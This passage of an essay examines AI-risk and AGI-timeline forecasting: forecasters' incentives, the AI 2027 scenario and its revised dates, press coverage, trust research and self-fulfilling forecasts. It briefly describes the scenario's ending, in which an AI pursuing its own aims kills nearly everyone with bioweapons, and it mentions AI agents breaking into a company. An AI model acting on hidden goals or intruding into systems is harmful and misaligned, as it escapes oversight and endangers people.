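But she could instead keep believing 10% and tell herself that somebody less careful would take her place. Hubinger's case shows that someone can have a high p(doom) and still work at an AI company. He may well be right that he does more good there. But if pay biases people in his position, it may bias their beliefs about what would happen if they left, and a survey of p(doom) alone would not detect that.

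Professional pride can also favour a low estimate. A scientist who has spent thirty years on a technique won't want to conclude that it may end the world. One of Taylor's readers thought the most convenient view for an AI researcher was that AGI is unrealistic or very distant, but narrower AI will change everything. A researcher who believes this can feel that the work is important without worrying about where it leads. A late date is also comforting to people outside the field. A student starting a seven-year medical training would rather not believe that machines will do the job better by the time she qualifies.

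Another motive is fear of ridicule. The idea that machines will rise up and kill everyone sounds like science fiction, and the defender who answered Sempere says he found it very hard to take seriously on an emotional level. He accepts that the AI safety community exerts social pressure to believe in the danger, but thinks the rest of society exerts stronger pressure against believing in it. An academic who remembers the AI winters might reasonably fear that saying "2030" would hurt her reputation, but have little such fear about saying "not in my lifetime".

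Nobody has measured these pressures well enough to estimate their combined effect, and some can push estimates in either direction. A think tank that calls AI both a great opportunity and a great danger is also promoting its own advice. Adopting the other side's view would require Barnett and colleagues to reconsider their company and Yudkowsky and Soares to disown their book.

### What a motive can show

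Suppose you think there is a 5% chance that AI is extremely dangerous, or odds of 1 to 19, and an expert warns you that it is. If she would give this warning 90% of the time when the danger was real and 10% of the time when it wasn't, her warning multiplies your odds by nine. They become 9 to 19, which is a probability of about 32%.

Now you learn that her funding depends on people being frightened, and you decide that she would give the warning 60% of the time even if there were no danger. Her warning then multiplies your odds by only 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, which brings you to about 7%. If she would give the same warning whatever the truth was, your estimate should stay at 5%. It shouldn't fall lower, because an uninformative warning isn't evidence of safety. The same reasoning applies to a reassuring engineer who holds $5 million in shares.

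This calculation covers only what you should believe on her word. If she also gives an argument you can check, her motives don't affect whether it is sound. Taylor anticipated this reply and answered that nobody can check the technical arguments in isolation. Non-experts depend on others to tell them which papers are accurate, and even which to read. That is a good reason to look for critics with different incentives, but it doesn't show that the arguments are wrong.

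Events since 2019 also show the limits of judging a forecast by the forecaster's motives. Taylor ended her essay with a survey in which 73% of technology executives expected AGI within ten years, and she thought people were being duped. The executives could still be wrong, since the ten years end in 2029, but AI has advanced far faster than most sceptics then expected. A reader who had distrusted the hype at the time wrote six years later that the boosters had been right about the direction, "whatever their incentives".

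### What the two sides disagreed about

The Forecasting Research Institute followed its tournament with an *adversarial collaboration*, in which 22 people who disagreed about AI risk worked together to find out why. The worried group, all experts in the subject, gave a median 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. The participants looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most.

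Neither group moved far towards the other. The participants expected that answering one of the best questions they found would narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only one point. Narayanan and Kapoor note that many of the disagreements stemmed from differences in worldview. For example, someone who thinks the world usually changes slowly and institutions adapt will want much more evidence before expecting a catastrophe than someone who thinks a more capable species normally displaces a weaker one.

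The two groups agreed much more about the distant future. The sceptics gave a median 30% chance that AI would do humanity severe harm within the next thousand years, such as a large fall in population, very low wellbeing or extinction. The worried group's median was 40%. So most of the sceptics saw a serious long-term risk from AI, and mainly doubted that it would destroy humanity this century.

If the disagreement goes beyond AI, salaries and social pressure within the AI world can't fully explain it. But the collaboration didn't measure anyone's motives, and people's worldviews may have led them into AI safety, or kept them out of it, long before they estimated p(doom).

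## What happened to writers who published dates?

What happens after a forecaster publishes a date is easier to observe than her motives. Daniel Kokotajlo's case is the best documented. He has given dates for AGI since 2018, and his colleagues keep a public record of how those dates have changed.

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a blog post describing the next five years of AI. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander jokes that "he got it all right", then lists the exceptions. Kokotajlo expected America to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025. Both happened in late 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda that didn't happen.

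OpenAI hired him about a year after the post. He had meant to continue the story to AGI but "chickened out" and stopped at 2026, as he admitted when he announced the sequel, *AI 2027*. He left OpenAI in 2024. According to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he put millions of dollars of his shares at risk by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. He then founded the AI Futures Project to write the rest of the story.

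### The year in the title

Kokotajlo published *AI 2027* (2025) that April with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Alexander. It is a story about an imaginary company, OpenBrain, whose AI speeds up its own research. During 2027 the AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming people at everything. In one ending, the company races on with an AI that has its own aims, and in 2030 that AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the other, the company slows down and people keep control. The team said its goal was "predictive accuracy" and that concrete predictions would let people judge years later who had been right.

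But by publication, both leading forecasters had median dates for AGI later than 2027. Kokotajlo's had been 2027 when the team started writing, and he moved it to 2028 two months before publication. Lifland's was 2031. The team kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it the most likely single year, and because, as Alexander wrote in the launch post, it "would be annoying to change". Alexander suggested thinking of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario".

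The most likely year, or *mode*, can be well before the median. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI an 18% chance of arriving in 2027, 14% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 9% in 2030, and spreads the remaining 49% thinly over later years. Her mode is 2027 and her median is 2030. She thinks AGI has an 82% chance of arriving after 2027, so a story in which it arrives that year will probably look too fast even if her probabilities are right.

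A story that takes the most likely turn at every step has a similar problem. Lifland gives the example of something very strange having a 3% chance of happening each month. It probably won't happen in any given month, but the chance of three years passing without it is only 0.97³⁶, or about 33%. If such surprises usually cause delays, a story that leaves them out will predict events too early. Lifland thinks the team probably included too few surprises.

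AI Futures Project wrote in a footnote to *AI 2027* that the story showed "something like our mode" and that the team's medians were somewhat later. But the main text described the AI's improvement over 2027 as "roughly our median guess". That phrase seems to refer to how fast AI would improve once it could do most of the research, but a reader could easily have thought it meant the year.

About a million people visited the scenario's website in its first few weeks, according to 80,000 Hours. Vice President JD Vance read the scenario, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Lifland said on the AXRP podcast, in *50* (2026), that the attention was around the 90th percentile of what he had expected. He thought the title made people focus on the date more than the team had expected. Many readers came to think AGI could arrive soon, which he considered the right direction, but some fixed on exactly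 2027 or were annoyed that 2027 wasn't the team's median.

Publishing specific dates also let readers find errors that they could not have found in a forecast of "soon". A reader named Peter Johnson pointed out problems with the model behind the dates, and the blogger titotal published a long critique of it. The team accepted some of titotal's points and changed the model, though Lifland thought titotal was too dismissive of such forecasting in general. In July 2025 Lifland moved his median from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model. He had also hoped that others would write rival scenarios, and was disappointed by how few good ones appeared.

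### How the newspapers reported the later dates

The table shows how the two forecasters' medians for AGI have changed. Most of the figures come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). AGI here means AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. Lifland inferred Kokotajlo's 2018 median from a 30% chance Kokotajlo had given for 2040. The last row subtracts a year and a half because both men said in April 2026 that their medians had moved by that much.

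| When | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when *AI 2027* came out | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

In January 2026 several newspapers reported that the dates had moved later. The *Guardian* wrote that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom", and the *Irish Examiner* ran the same story under the headline *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. Kokotajlo had postponed his forecast for when AI could write software without people, which would speed up progress towards superintelligence, but he had not given a new date for when AI might destroy humanity.

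The AI Futures Project complained of three errors in the coverage. Some newspapers implied that the team had been confident about 2027. Some compared the old mode (the single most likely year) with newer figures that weren't modes, which made the change look larger. Some attributed the dates on the project's website to Kokotajlo, although the site was then using Lifland's settings and labelled them as his.

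These mistakes could add years to the apparent delay. Kokotajlo's own median had moved back about two and a half years since publication, from 2028 to the end of 2030. A reader who mistook both the 2027 in the title and Lifland's median of January 2035 for Kokotajlo's medians would see a delay of about eight years.

The newspapers were still right about which way the forecast had moved. Kokotajlo had written in November 2025 that things were going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario. The project also conceded that the comparison was tricky because it had not prominently displayed its old medians or its new modes. According to a comment under *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the project wrote to every publication, and the only one that replied denied that anything was wrong.

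News headlines reported that Kokotajlo had pushed his forecast later but left out that his median had moved about 43 years earlier between 2018 and 2024. The delay reversed a small part of that shift.

### Marking their own predictions

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. They estimated that AI had progressed at roughly 65% of the predicted pace on quantitative measures, and that most of their descriptive predictions were on schedule (AI Futures Project, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026). The table gives some of the results. SWE-bench Verified is a test in which an AI fixes real software bugs.

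| Measure | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | by June 2025 | by October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The SWE-bench forecast was much too high. When they made it, the best score was 72%. They expected it to rise 13 points to 85%, but it rose only 2.5 points to 74.5%.

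The overall 65% depends on how they combined the measures. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, where progress was mostly on schedule. Counting every prediction equally would have given an average of 75%. They averaged by category instead to keep computing power from dominating the result, which lowered their own score.

The same result can count as a hit or a miss, depending on which forecast it is compared with. METR, the organisation that tests AI models, measures AI's *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, judged by how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon at 80% reliability had grown at 1.04 times the pace in a typical run of the team's model. But the graph the team had published with the scenario contained an error and showed faster growth, and the horizon had grown at only 0.66 times that pace. The 0.66 figure is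 fairer for judging what the team told the public, while the 1.04 figure is more useful for deciding whether to trust the model.

The team used the pace to work out new dates. In the story, AI takes over all coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year. The start of 2027 was 21 months after publication, and the end was 33 months after. At 65% of the pace, those waits become

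21 / 0.65 ≈ 32 months and 33 / 0.65 ≈ 51 months,

which gives late 2027 and mid-2029. The team also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow down, so it moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

Forecasters who grade themselves can be too generous, but this team published its predictions in a spreadsheet, so anyone can regrade them. One reader did so in the comments, objecting that the team had judged one company to be up to two months ahead without saying which.

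### Earlier again

Two months later both men moved their dates earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) dealt mainly with the *automated coder*, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

They gave several reasons. New models had continued the fast growth in METR's time horizons, and METR had revised its own measurements. Kokotajlo now thought the horizon was doubling every 4 months, and Lifland every 4.5 months; both had previously estimated 5.5 months. Revenue from Anthropic's coding tool had passed $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release.

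Kokotajlo also changed one judgment, about how capable an automated coder must be. He had thought it would need to complete, with 80% reliability, tasks that take a person three years. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, impressed him so much that he lowered this to one year. Dividing the requirement by three removes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at one doubling every four months. Roughly a third of his year-and-a-half revision therefore came from this change in judgment, and most of the rest from faster measured progress.

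The newest update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), came out in August and moved the dates slightly earlier again. It put progress at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace, up from 65% in February. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the team had stopped counting some of its older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, so the SWE-bench miss no longer lowered the average.

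The three also admitted newer misses. In the scenario, the Chinese government puts its AI companies under central direction in mid-2026, but the three concluded that nothing like this had happened. The largest error they listed was about public opinion, because the survey they had chosen showed no growth in concern about AI.

They had also found a simpler way to estimate when the automated coder would arrive. *Coding uplift* is how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. Kokotajlo put it at 2, and thought an automated coder would correspond to about 20. The method assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate, and he thought each doubling took five months. The wait is then

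5 × log₂[(20 − 1) / (2 − 1)] ≈ 21 months,

which from August 2026 leads to about May 2028.

The forecast date depends heavily on the starting uplift. A METR study had found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR considered too low because developers who found AI most useful were less willing to take part. In a survey by Anthropic, the company's staff had put their own uplift at about 4, which was probably an exaggeration. With the other inputs unchanged, starting from 1.2 gives about May 2029, and starting from 4 gives September 2027.

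Kokotajlo was struck that this method, the one based on time horizons and a third based on company revenue gave him nearly the same date, and he said this made him somewhat more confident. But he chose the inputs for all three, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate forecasters would be. The team tried not to look at the results while choosing the numbers, but acknowledged that it might have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views.

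The August update also changed what the dates mean. Earlier forecasts left it unclear whether the team had accounted for governments slowing AI down, and some members had assumed one thing while the supporting documents implied another. All the dates now assume that AI develops as fast as technically feasible. This assumption is clearer but makes the forecasts harder to score. If 2028 passes without an automated coder and companies have paused some of their work, people will have to argue over whether the pauses caused the delay.

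A reader pointed out that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians had not converged, even though the two had shared data and a model for years. Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning.

### Cotra, Yudkowsky and OpenAI

Two years after her 2020 report, Ajeya Cotra also publicly moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. Her expected wait had fallen from about 30 years to about 18, which doesn't fit well with the rule Yudkowsky had cited against her, that forecasts always put strong AI thirty years away.

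Lifland thinks Cotra's revision may have been one reason his own median fell from about 2050 in 2022 to 2038 in early 2024. It is hard to find anyone who thinks less of her for revising her date, and her critics mostly object that the original date was too late.

Yudkowsky's early dates have done him more harm. Ben Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* reviews predictions Yudkowsky made around the age of twenty. In 1999, Yudkowsky expected transformative nanotechnology no later than 2010 and thought it would wipe out humanity by default. In 2001, he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass people between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

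Garfinkel used these misses to argue that people should defer less to Yudkowsky about AI risk today. The misses are fair evidence of how confident Yudkowsky was as a young man, but weaker evidence about him now, because he has since spent two decades on the subject, largely stopped giving dates, and disowned his writing from that period. Still, the episode shows that critics can use a dated forecast against its writer many years later. Yudkowsky's vaguer statements from the same years would have been much less useful to them.

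Companies publish dates too. In October 2025 Sam Altman said OpenAI aimed to have an automated AI "research intern" by the following September, and warned that it might fail completely at this goal. In September 2026 OpenAI said it had succeeded, by its own measurements. The company had set the goal, decided what counted as an intern and judged the result, so its reported success is much weaker evidence than a prediction somebody else has checked. The date was also a target for OpenAI's own staff rather than a forecast about the whole industry.

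Anthropic has predicted very powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* expects this prediction to be clearly refuted by the middle of that year. It also complains that Anthropic hasn't made clear how likely it thinks the prediction is. Some of the company's wording, such as "we expect", suggests a probability above 50%. If Anthropic had given a figure, readers would know how much to count against it if the prediction turns out to be wrong.

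### Misses in the cautious direction

Forecasters who expected AI to progress slowly have also been wrong. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored the questions from its 2022 tournament whose answers were already known. One was whether an AI would win a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school pupils. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the AI experts 8.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

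Across four questions about AI progress, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the experts had given 24.6%. The same two groups had also disagreed widely about extinction risk. This result is a reason to trust the superforecasters less about the speed of AI, but it isn't evidence of whether their extinction estimates were also too low.

In July 2022, Lifland wrote that he and the crowd had "badly underestimated" progress on two tests, one of mathematics and one of general knowledge, and he moved his median forecast for the arrival of AGI from 2060 to about 2050.

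Forecasts for 2025 were wrong in both directions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that forecasters overestimated how well that year's models would do on benchmarks. In a survey for the same year, forecasters expected the best SWE-bench Verified score to be 88%, but it was 81%. But they expected the leading AI companies to earn about half of what they did. Whether forecasters seem to exaggerate or to be too timid therefore depends on whether one looks at benchmarks or revenue.

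Forecasts that prove too cautious are easier to overlook. If someone predicts AGI in 2027 and is wrong, people will notice on the first day of 2028, but a prediction that AGI is decades away gives them no date on which to check it. When an AI unexpectedly wins a medal, reporters write about the AI, and few look up who had thought it impossible.

### Crying wolf

A wrong date might lead people to ignore later warnings, as in the fable of the boy who cried wolf. In December 2025, *MIT Technology Review* reported this worry among people in AI safety. Sceptics raise it too, but people who believe the danger is real have the most to lose if nobody listens.

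On an effective altruism forum, one member told Lifland that the choice of 2027 seemed slightly disingenuous. He feared that once the year had passed, people would say the tech crowd is always wrong and miss the point of the story. He would have set the story between 2028 and 2030 to keep it relevant for longer. He thought even 2030 sounds like science fiction to most people, so a later date would have lost little of the effect.

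Another member answered that prudence can also favour the early date, because people should hear about a serious danger that might arrive much sooner than they expect, even if the chance of that is below 50%. Lifland thought the most likely year was a reasonable choice as long as it wasn't extreme and the team was open about it.

Both have a point, because the title can be read as a warning or as a prediction. In the AXRP interview, Lifland thought Kokotajlo still gave AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. That is far too high to ignore, so the date is defensible as a warning, but it is a poor prediction because it has about an 80% chance of being wrong. Readers can't tell from the title which was intended. Alexander suggested in a separate post that it was a fast scenario, and the clearest explanation on the scenario's own page dates from November 2025, seven months after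 publication.

People who warn about lost credibility have mostly asserted it without evidence. Nobody seems to have asked the same readers how much they trusted AI forecasters before and after a date changed. The available evidence is weak, but it suggests that forecasters keep their credibility. In July 2026, six months after the newspapers reported the delayed forecast, Axios gave advance coverage to the AI Futures Project's next essay, which proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September.

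Those events show that journalists and politicians still wanted to hear from him. They might have wanted to anyway after a summer in which AI agents broke into another company. A senator's invitation also doesn't show what voters think, and the real test won't come until 2027 has passed.

Other people's forecasts have been more clearly wrong, yet they are still heard in the debate. Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025, which *2025 in AI predictions* marks as mostly false. He still gets plenty of attention for what he says about AI, but he is famous for other reasons, and a little-known researcher might not be forgiven so easily.

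### Experiments on trust

Psychologists have tested how a failed forecast affects trust, though not with forecasts about AI. In *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur* (2019), Sarah Jenkins, Adam Harris and Murray Lark had people read forecasts in which an expert gave an outcome a low probability. Some read the word "unlikely", some a number such as 20%, some a numerical range, and others a mixture of words and numbers. They then learned that the outcome had happened and rated the expert's credibility.

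The expert kept the most credibility after giving a number, and it made no difference whether it was a single figure or a range. A reader who has seen "20%" can remember that the event was expected in one case out of five, whereas "unlikely" sounds more like a promise that it won't happen.

This supports giving probabilities, but *AI 2027* had a year in its title and no probability. The experiment also tested the opposite kind of failure, in which experts called something unlikely and it happened. A reader of *AI 2027* may think something was likely and see it fail to happen. The same reasoning should apply, since someone who had read "20% by the end of 2027" would have less reason to feel misled if it hadn't happened by then, but Jenkins and colleagues didn't test this.

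Forecasters sometimes leave out their uncertainty because they think it will make them look weak. Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons examined this in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), with 11 studies and 4,806 participants. People rated advice about uncertain events, such as the results of sports matches, or chose between two advisers. They thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but they didn't mark advisers down for giving a probability or a range, or for saying that one result was more likely than another. When choosing between advisers, they tended to prefer the one who admitted uncertainty over the one who claimed to be certain.

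So starting a forecast with "I don't know when AGI will come" may make it sound weaker than it needs to, even if the writer then gives odds. Kokotajlo's "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though" is closer to the answers that Gaertig and Simmons's participants accepted.

Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) studied facts instead of forecasts in *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers*. In five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website, participants read figures such as the number of unemployed people in Britain. Some saw the figure alone, some with a numerical range, and others with a verbal statement that the true figure might be somewhat higher or lower. People noticed the uncertainty, but it lowered their trust only slightly, and mostly when it was expressed in words.

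None of these experiments used forecasts about AI. Unemployment figures come from an established method and sports results arrive within days, but a date for AGI comes from a disputed model, can change several times before anyone can check it, and reaches most people through a headline that may have left out the range. Participants never saw a forecaster move from 2027 to 2030 and then back to 2029, so the experiments don't show whether people would take such changes for honesty or guesswork.

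Researchers could test fairly cheaply whether a missed date hurts a forecaster's credibility. They could show one group of readers "AGI in 2027", a second "a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2027", and a third "AGI may come soon". They could then tell all three groups that 2027 had passed without AGI and ask how seriously they would take the same forecaster's next warning. Comparing the third group with the other two would show whether writers who avoid dates are right to assume that this protects their credibility.

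## Can publishing a forecast change the outcome?

Publishing a forecast can change how likely it is to come true. If 2027 passes without AGI, the forecasters may have been wrong, or people may have listened to them. If readers of *AI 2027* had persuaded the leading companies to slow down, the scenario would look mistaken because people had acted on it. A forecast that makes itself less likely to come true is *self-defeating*. One that makes itself more likely is *self-fulfilling*, as when a newspaper predicts that a bank will fail and customers rush to withdraw their money.

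Many forecasts don't affect the outcome. In Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, Saffron Huang, who studies AI's effects on society at Anthropic, and her host contrasted predictions about who would become pope, which had no bearing on the choice, with venture capital, where investors fund a technology they expect to win and the money helps it win. The host also raised the theory that Hillary Clinton lost the 2016 election partly because forecasters were so sure she would win that some supporters didn't bother to vote. She admitted that this was conjecture, since nobody is going to volunteer that they stayed home for that reason.

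### A figure that depends on its readers

Suppose a catastrophe is 10% likely if governments and companies take certain precautions, and 60% likely if they don't. A forecaster thinks they are 80% likely to take them, so her overall figure is

0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60% = 20%.

She publishes it. Her readers had feared worse, so they relax, and the chance of precautions falls to 20%. The risk is now

0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 60% = 50%.

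The forecaster's 20% estimate was right until she published it. If she corrects it to 50%, readers may become alarmed and make precautions 80% likely again, which would bring the risk back to 20% and make the correction wrong too.

To publish a figure that stays right, she has to allow for the response. Suppose the chance of precautions rises steadily with the figure she announces, from 20% if she says 20% to 80% if she says 50%. If she says 35%, precautions are 50% likely and the risk is

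0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 60% = 35%.

This is the only figure that her readers' response leaves unchanged. Mathematicians call such a value a *fixed point*.

Readers might also react the other way. Suppose a figure below 35% persuades them that disaster is avoidable, so precautions are 80% likely, but a figure of 35% or more persuades them that the situation is hopeless, and the chance of precautions falls to 20%.

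| She publishes | Chance of precautions | Resulting risk |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 20% |
| 30% | 80% | 20% |
| 40% | 20% | 50% |
| 50% | 20% | 50% |

Now there are two stable values, 20% and 50%, because each would be correct if she published it. She can't find out which is correct by studying AI more closely, because that depends on which one she publishes.

Paying her for accuracy wouldn't reliably help. Under the Brier score, her expected penalty would be 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 if she published 20% and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 if she published 50%, so she would choose 20%, the safer figure. But the score rewards predictable outcomes, whether or not they are good. If the stable values were 50% and 90%, the penalties would be 0.25 and 0.09, so she would do better to publish 90% and make disaster more likely, assuming she could still be paid afterwards.

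Real readers would probably respond far less strongly than these. If her announcement changes the chance of precautions by only one percentage point, it changes the risk by half a point, much less than her uncertainty about everything else.

### Two figures in place of one

The forecaster could instead publish both conditional estimates, 10% with precautions and 60% without. Neither depends on how likely people are to take precautions, so they don't become wrong if readers relax or panic. Readers can also calculate the overall risk from their own estimate of how likely precautions are. Each ten percentage points they add to that estimate lowers the overall risk by five points.

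An official can also learn from the two figures how much the precautions would reduce the risk, which the overall 20% doesn't show. Another forecaster might say 20% because he thinks a catastrophe is that likely whatever anyone does. A third might put the risk at 15% with precautions and 40% without, and think precautions 80% likely, which also comes to 20%. An official who heard only the overall figures would think the three agreed, although the first thinks precautions reduce the risk by 50 percentage points, the second by nothing, and the third by 25.

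Yudkowsky's "action-conditional doom" and the dates that the AI Futures Project has published since August 2026 are both figures of this kind. The project's dates are conditional on nobody slowing AI down, so if governments read them and impose a pause, that won't prove the project wrong.

The forecaster still has to define the precautions, because "if humanity is careful" could mean almost anything. She also has to separate the effect of the precautions from the conditions that prompt them. Governments may act mainly in futures where AI has already done something terrible, and those futures are more dangerous even before governments act. The risk *given* precautions could then be high even if the precautions help, just as people in hospital are more likely to die than people at home. An official needs to know what the risk would be if somebody imposed the precautions on the world as it is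 now.

### An 8% chance of divorce

The LessWrong critic who compared p(doom) to guessing the number of beans in a jar also calls it fatalistic. He asks how likely you are to say "Zimbabwe" in the next 60 seconds. He argues that somebody watching you might sensibly estimate a probability, but you should ask yourself what you want to say.

He then imagines telling his wife that he sees an 8% chance of them divorcing in the next five years. She might reasonably take this to mean that he doesn't believe in the marriage, and reply with 14%. He would then raise his own figure, and the exchange could lead to the divorce they were only trying to predict. He thinks they would do better to ask each other whether they want to stay married, and to accept "yes" as an answer.

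The critic sees the same danger when leaders of companies or countries predict that their rivals won't slow down. The rivals infer that these leaders don't expect to cooperate, and so probably don't intend to, which gives the rivals less reason to hold back. Huang's host describes a similar spiral early in the Cold War, when a government that believed its adversary wanted to escalate would interpret any move as escalation and respond in ways that led to more escalation.

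A low figure can mislead people too. The critic has met people who think charging ahead would be extremely dangerous, but whose p(doom) is low because they expect that danger to frighten people into stopping ("Humanity isn't that stupid"). Anyone who hears only their number will conclude that there is little to fear. Giving the risk of charging ahead as a separate figure would prevent that mistake.

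One of the critic's readers answered that he does have a probability for AI killing everyone, and that it already takes his own actions into account. He thought the risk would differ by less than 0.01 percentage points between his best and worst possible conduct. He agreed that international action might lower the risk a great deal, but said he could hardly affect whether such action happened. Another reader had tried the critic's argument in person, and people asked him whether he really thought he could change the chance of the world ending by more than a couple of percent. He conceded that this was a pretty good reply.

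The critic answers that people act as members of groups. A country's response to AI comes from what its citizens say and try to do, so if each of them decides that one person can't matter, together they determine that response. He objects to the question "What can one vote do?" for the same reason. Some readers doubted that one person's reasoning is linked closely enough to other people's for this argument to work.

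The reader who talked about 0.01 points is right that his own choices hardly affect his estimate, but they could still matter a great deal, since 0.01% of eight billion people is 800,000 expected deaths. The reply also works only for people without much power. When Dario Amodei puts the chance of things going really badly at up to 25%, his figure is partly a forecast of what Anthropic, the company he runs, will do. He could more usefully estimate how likely a disaster is if Anthropic carries on and how likely it is if Anthropic stops.

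A gloomy forecast doesn't have to make people give up. Another of the critic's readers compares himself to the captain of a high-school football team playing top professionals, who should try everything he can think of to win but would be foolish to expect a victory. The reader concedes that most people confuse expecting to lose with not trying, so giving the odds may be bad publicity. A forecaster in the same discussion found changes in either direction motivating. When their p(doom) rose from 70% to 80%, they thought harder about whether they were doing the most helpful things, and when it fell to 60%, they became more confident that their work could succeed. But people who follow their own estimates this closely are unusual, and a newspaper reader could react quite differently.

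### Fear of starting a race

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive may affect investors and generals more than p(doom) does. Someone who expects AGI in three years may feel he has to spend billions on it before a rival does, but he would have little reason to spend that much now if he expected it in thirty. Writers who expect AGI soon therefore worry that publishing their dates will make it arrive sooner. They use the term *information hazard* for information that causes harm when it spreads.

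The American response to Japan's Fifth Generation project is only a partial precedent, because the Americans were reacting to a rival's programme rather than a writer's forecast. The danger also depends on what investors already believe. *AI 2027* points out that by April 2025 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, so investors would have learned little from one more early date from outside those companies.

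Ajeya Cotra put her 2020 *Draft report on AI timelines* in an online folder that any LessWrong reader could open, though people sometimes describe the report as a case of restraint. She asked readers not to share it widely "in a low-bandwidth way", such as by posting its main graphs on Facebook or Twitter. She didn't mention an AI race among her reasons, which were that the estimates were still changing, that there might be errors, and that the conclusions weren't yet Open Philanthropy's institutional view.

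Cotra's readers could still pass on the date. Rohin Shah posted a long summary under *Draft report on AI timelines* and removed the graphs because they were easy to share without explanation, but he included the median year, 2052. Someone worried about a race might have been more concerned by the spending estimates. The draft estimated that developers would pay about $1 billion to train a single AI in 2025, and Cotra thought that low hundreds of billions would likely be possible by 2040. She shared all of this openly, so her request is evidence that she worried about people misunderstanding the draft, but not that she worried about what investors who understood it might do.

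The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) went much further in November 2018, but with research rather than forecasts. Its *2018 Update* announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would stay inside the organisation unless staff explicitly decided to release them.

MIRI was trying to work out the basic concepts needed to make AI pursue a chosen aim, and it couldn't tell whether its ideas would also help people build more powerful AI. It thought its results might turn out to be like interval arithmetic, which tracks the possible error in a computer's calculation but can't make the calculation faster. Or they might be like probability theory, which researchers relied on to develop programs that recognise pictures of cats, although the theory can't do that by itself. MIRI thought it could take years to find out which.

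Researchers reported that they could think more freely at closed retreats, where they knew nobody would share their ideas. Secrecy also meant they spent less time explaining half-formed work to outsiders, who MIRI thought gained little from it. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) quoted Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, who thought MIRI's move to secrecy was useful, if only because other researchers would learn from the consequences.

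In the announcement, MIRI wrote that many of its staff thought short timelines were at least plausible, and that they disagreed with each other. It added that leaking its ideas would matter less if AGI was close, because other researchers would have little time to use them. So MIRI kept its mathematics secret but said publicly, without giving figures, that AGI might come soon. In 2024 it turned towards policy and public outreach, which a reader welcomed in a comment on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*.

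Yudkowsky and the secretive organisation that Jessica Taylor described are closer examples, because both held back reasoning about timelines. But they mainly fear that engineers will learn something from the reasoning. A forecaster with the same fear could publish the date alone, although readers would then have no way to judge it.

### Huang's objection to *AI 2027*

Shortly after *AI 2027* appeared, Huang wrote that trying to predict AI accurately was "highly counterproductive for good outcomes". She thought its writers had used their credentials as forecasters to make the near future look inevitable, especially to people who hadn't thought much about AI. She asked why they hadn't pointed out where people could still change the scenario if they really hoped it wouldn't happen.

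Huang's evidence is the story's plot, which depends on whether an oversight committee votes 6–4 or 4–6. One result leads to human extinction and the other to people settling the solar system. A reader who isn't on the committee can only wait. Huang also thought the story gave too small a part to agreements between countries, which are central to climate policy. A friend of hers who works in AI safety found the story discouraging.

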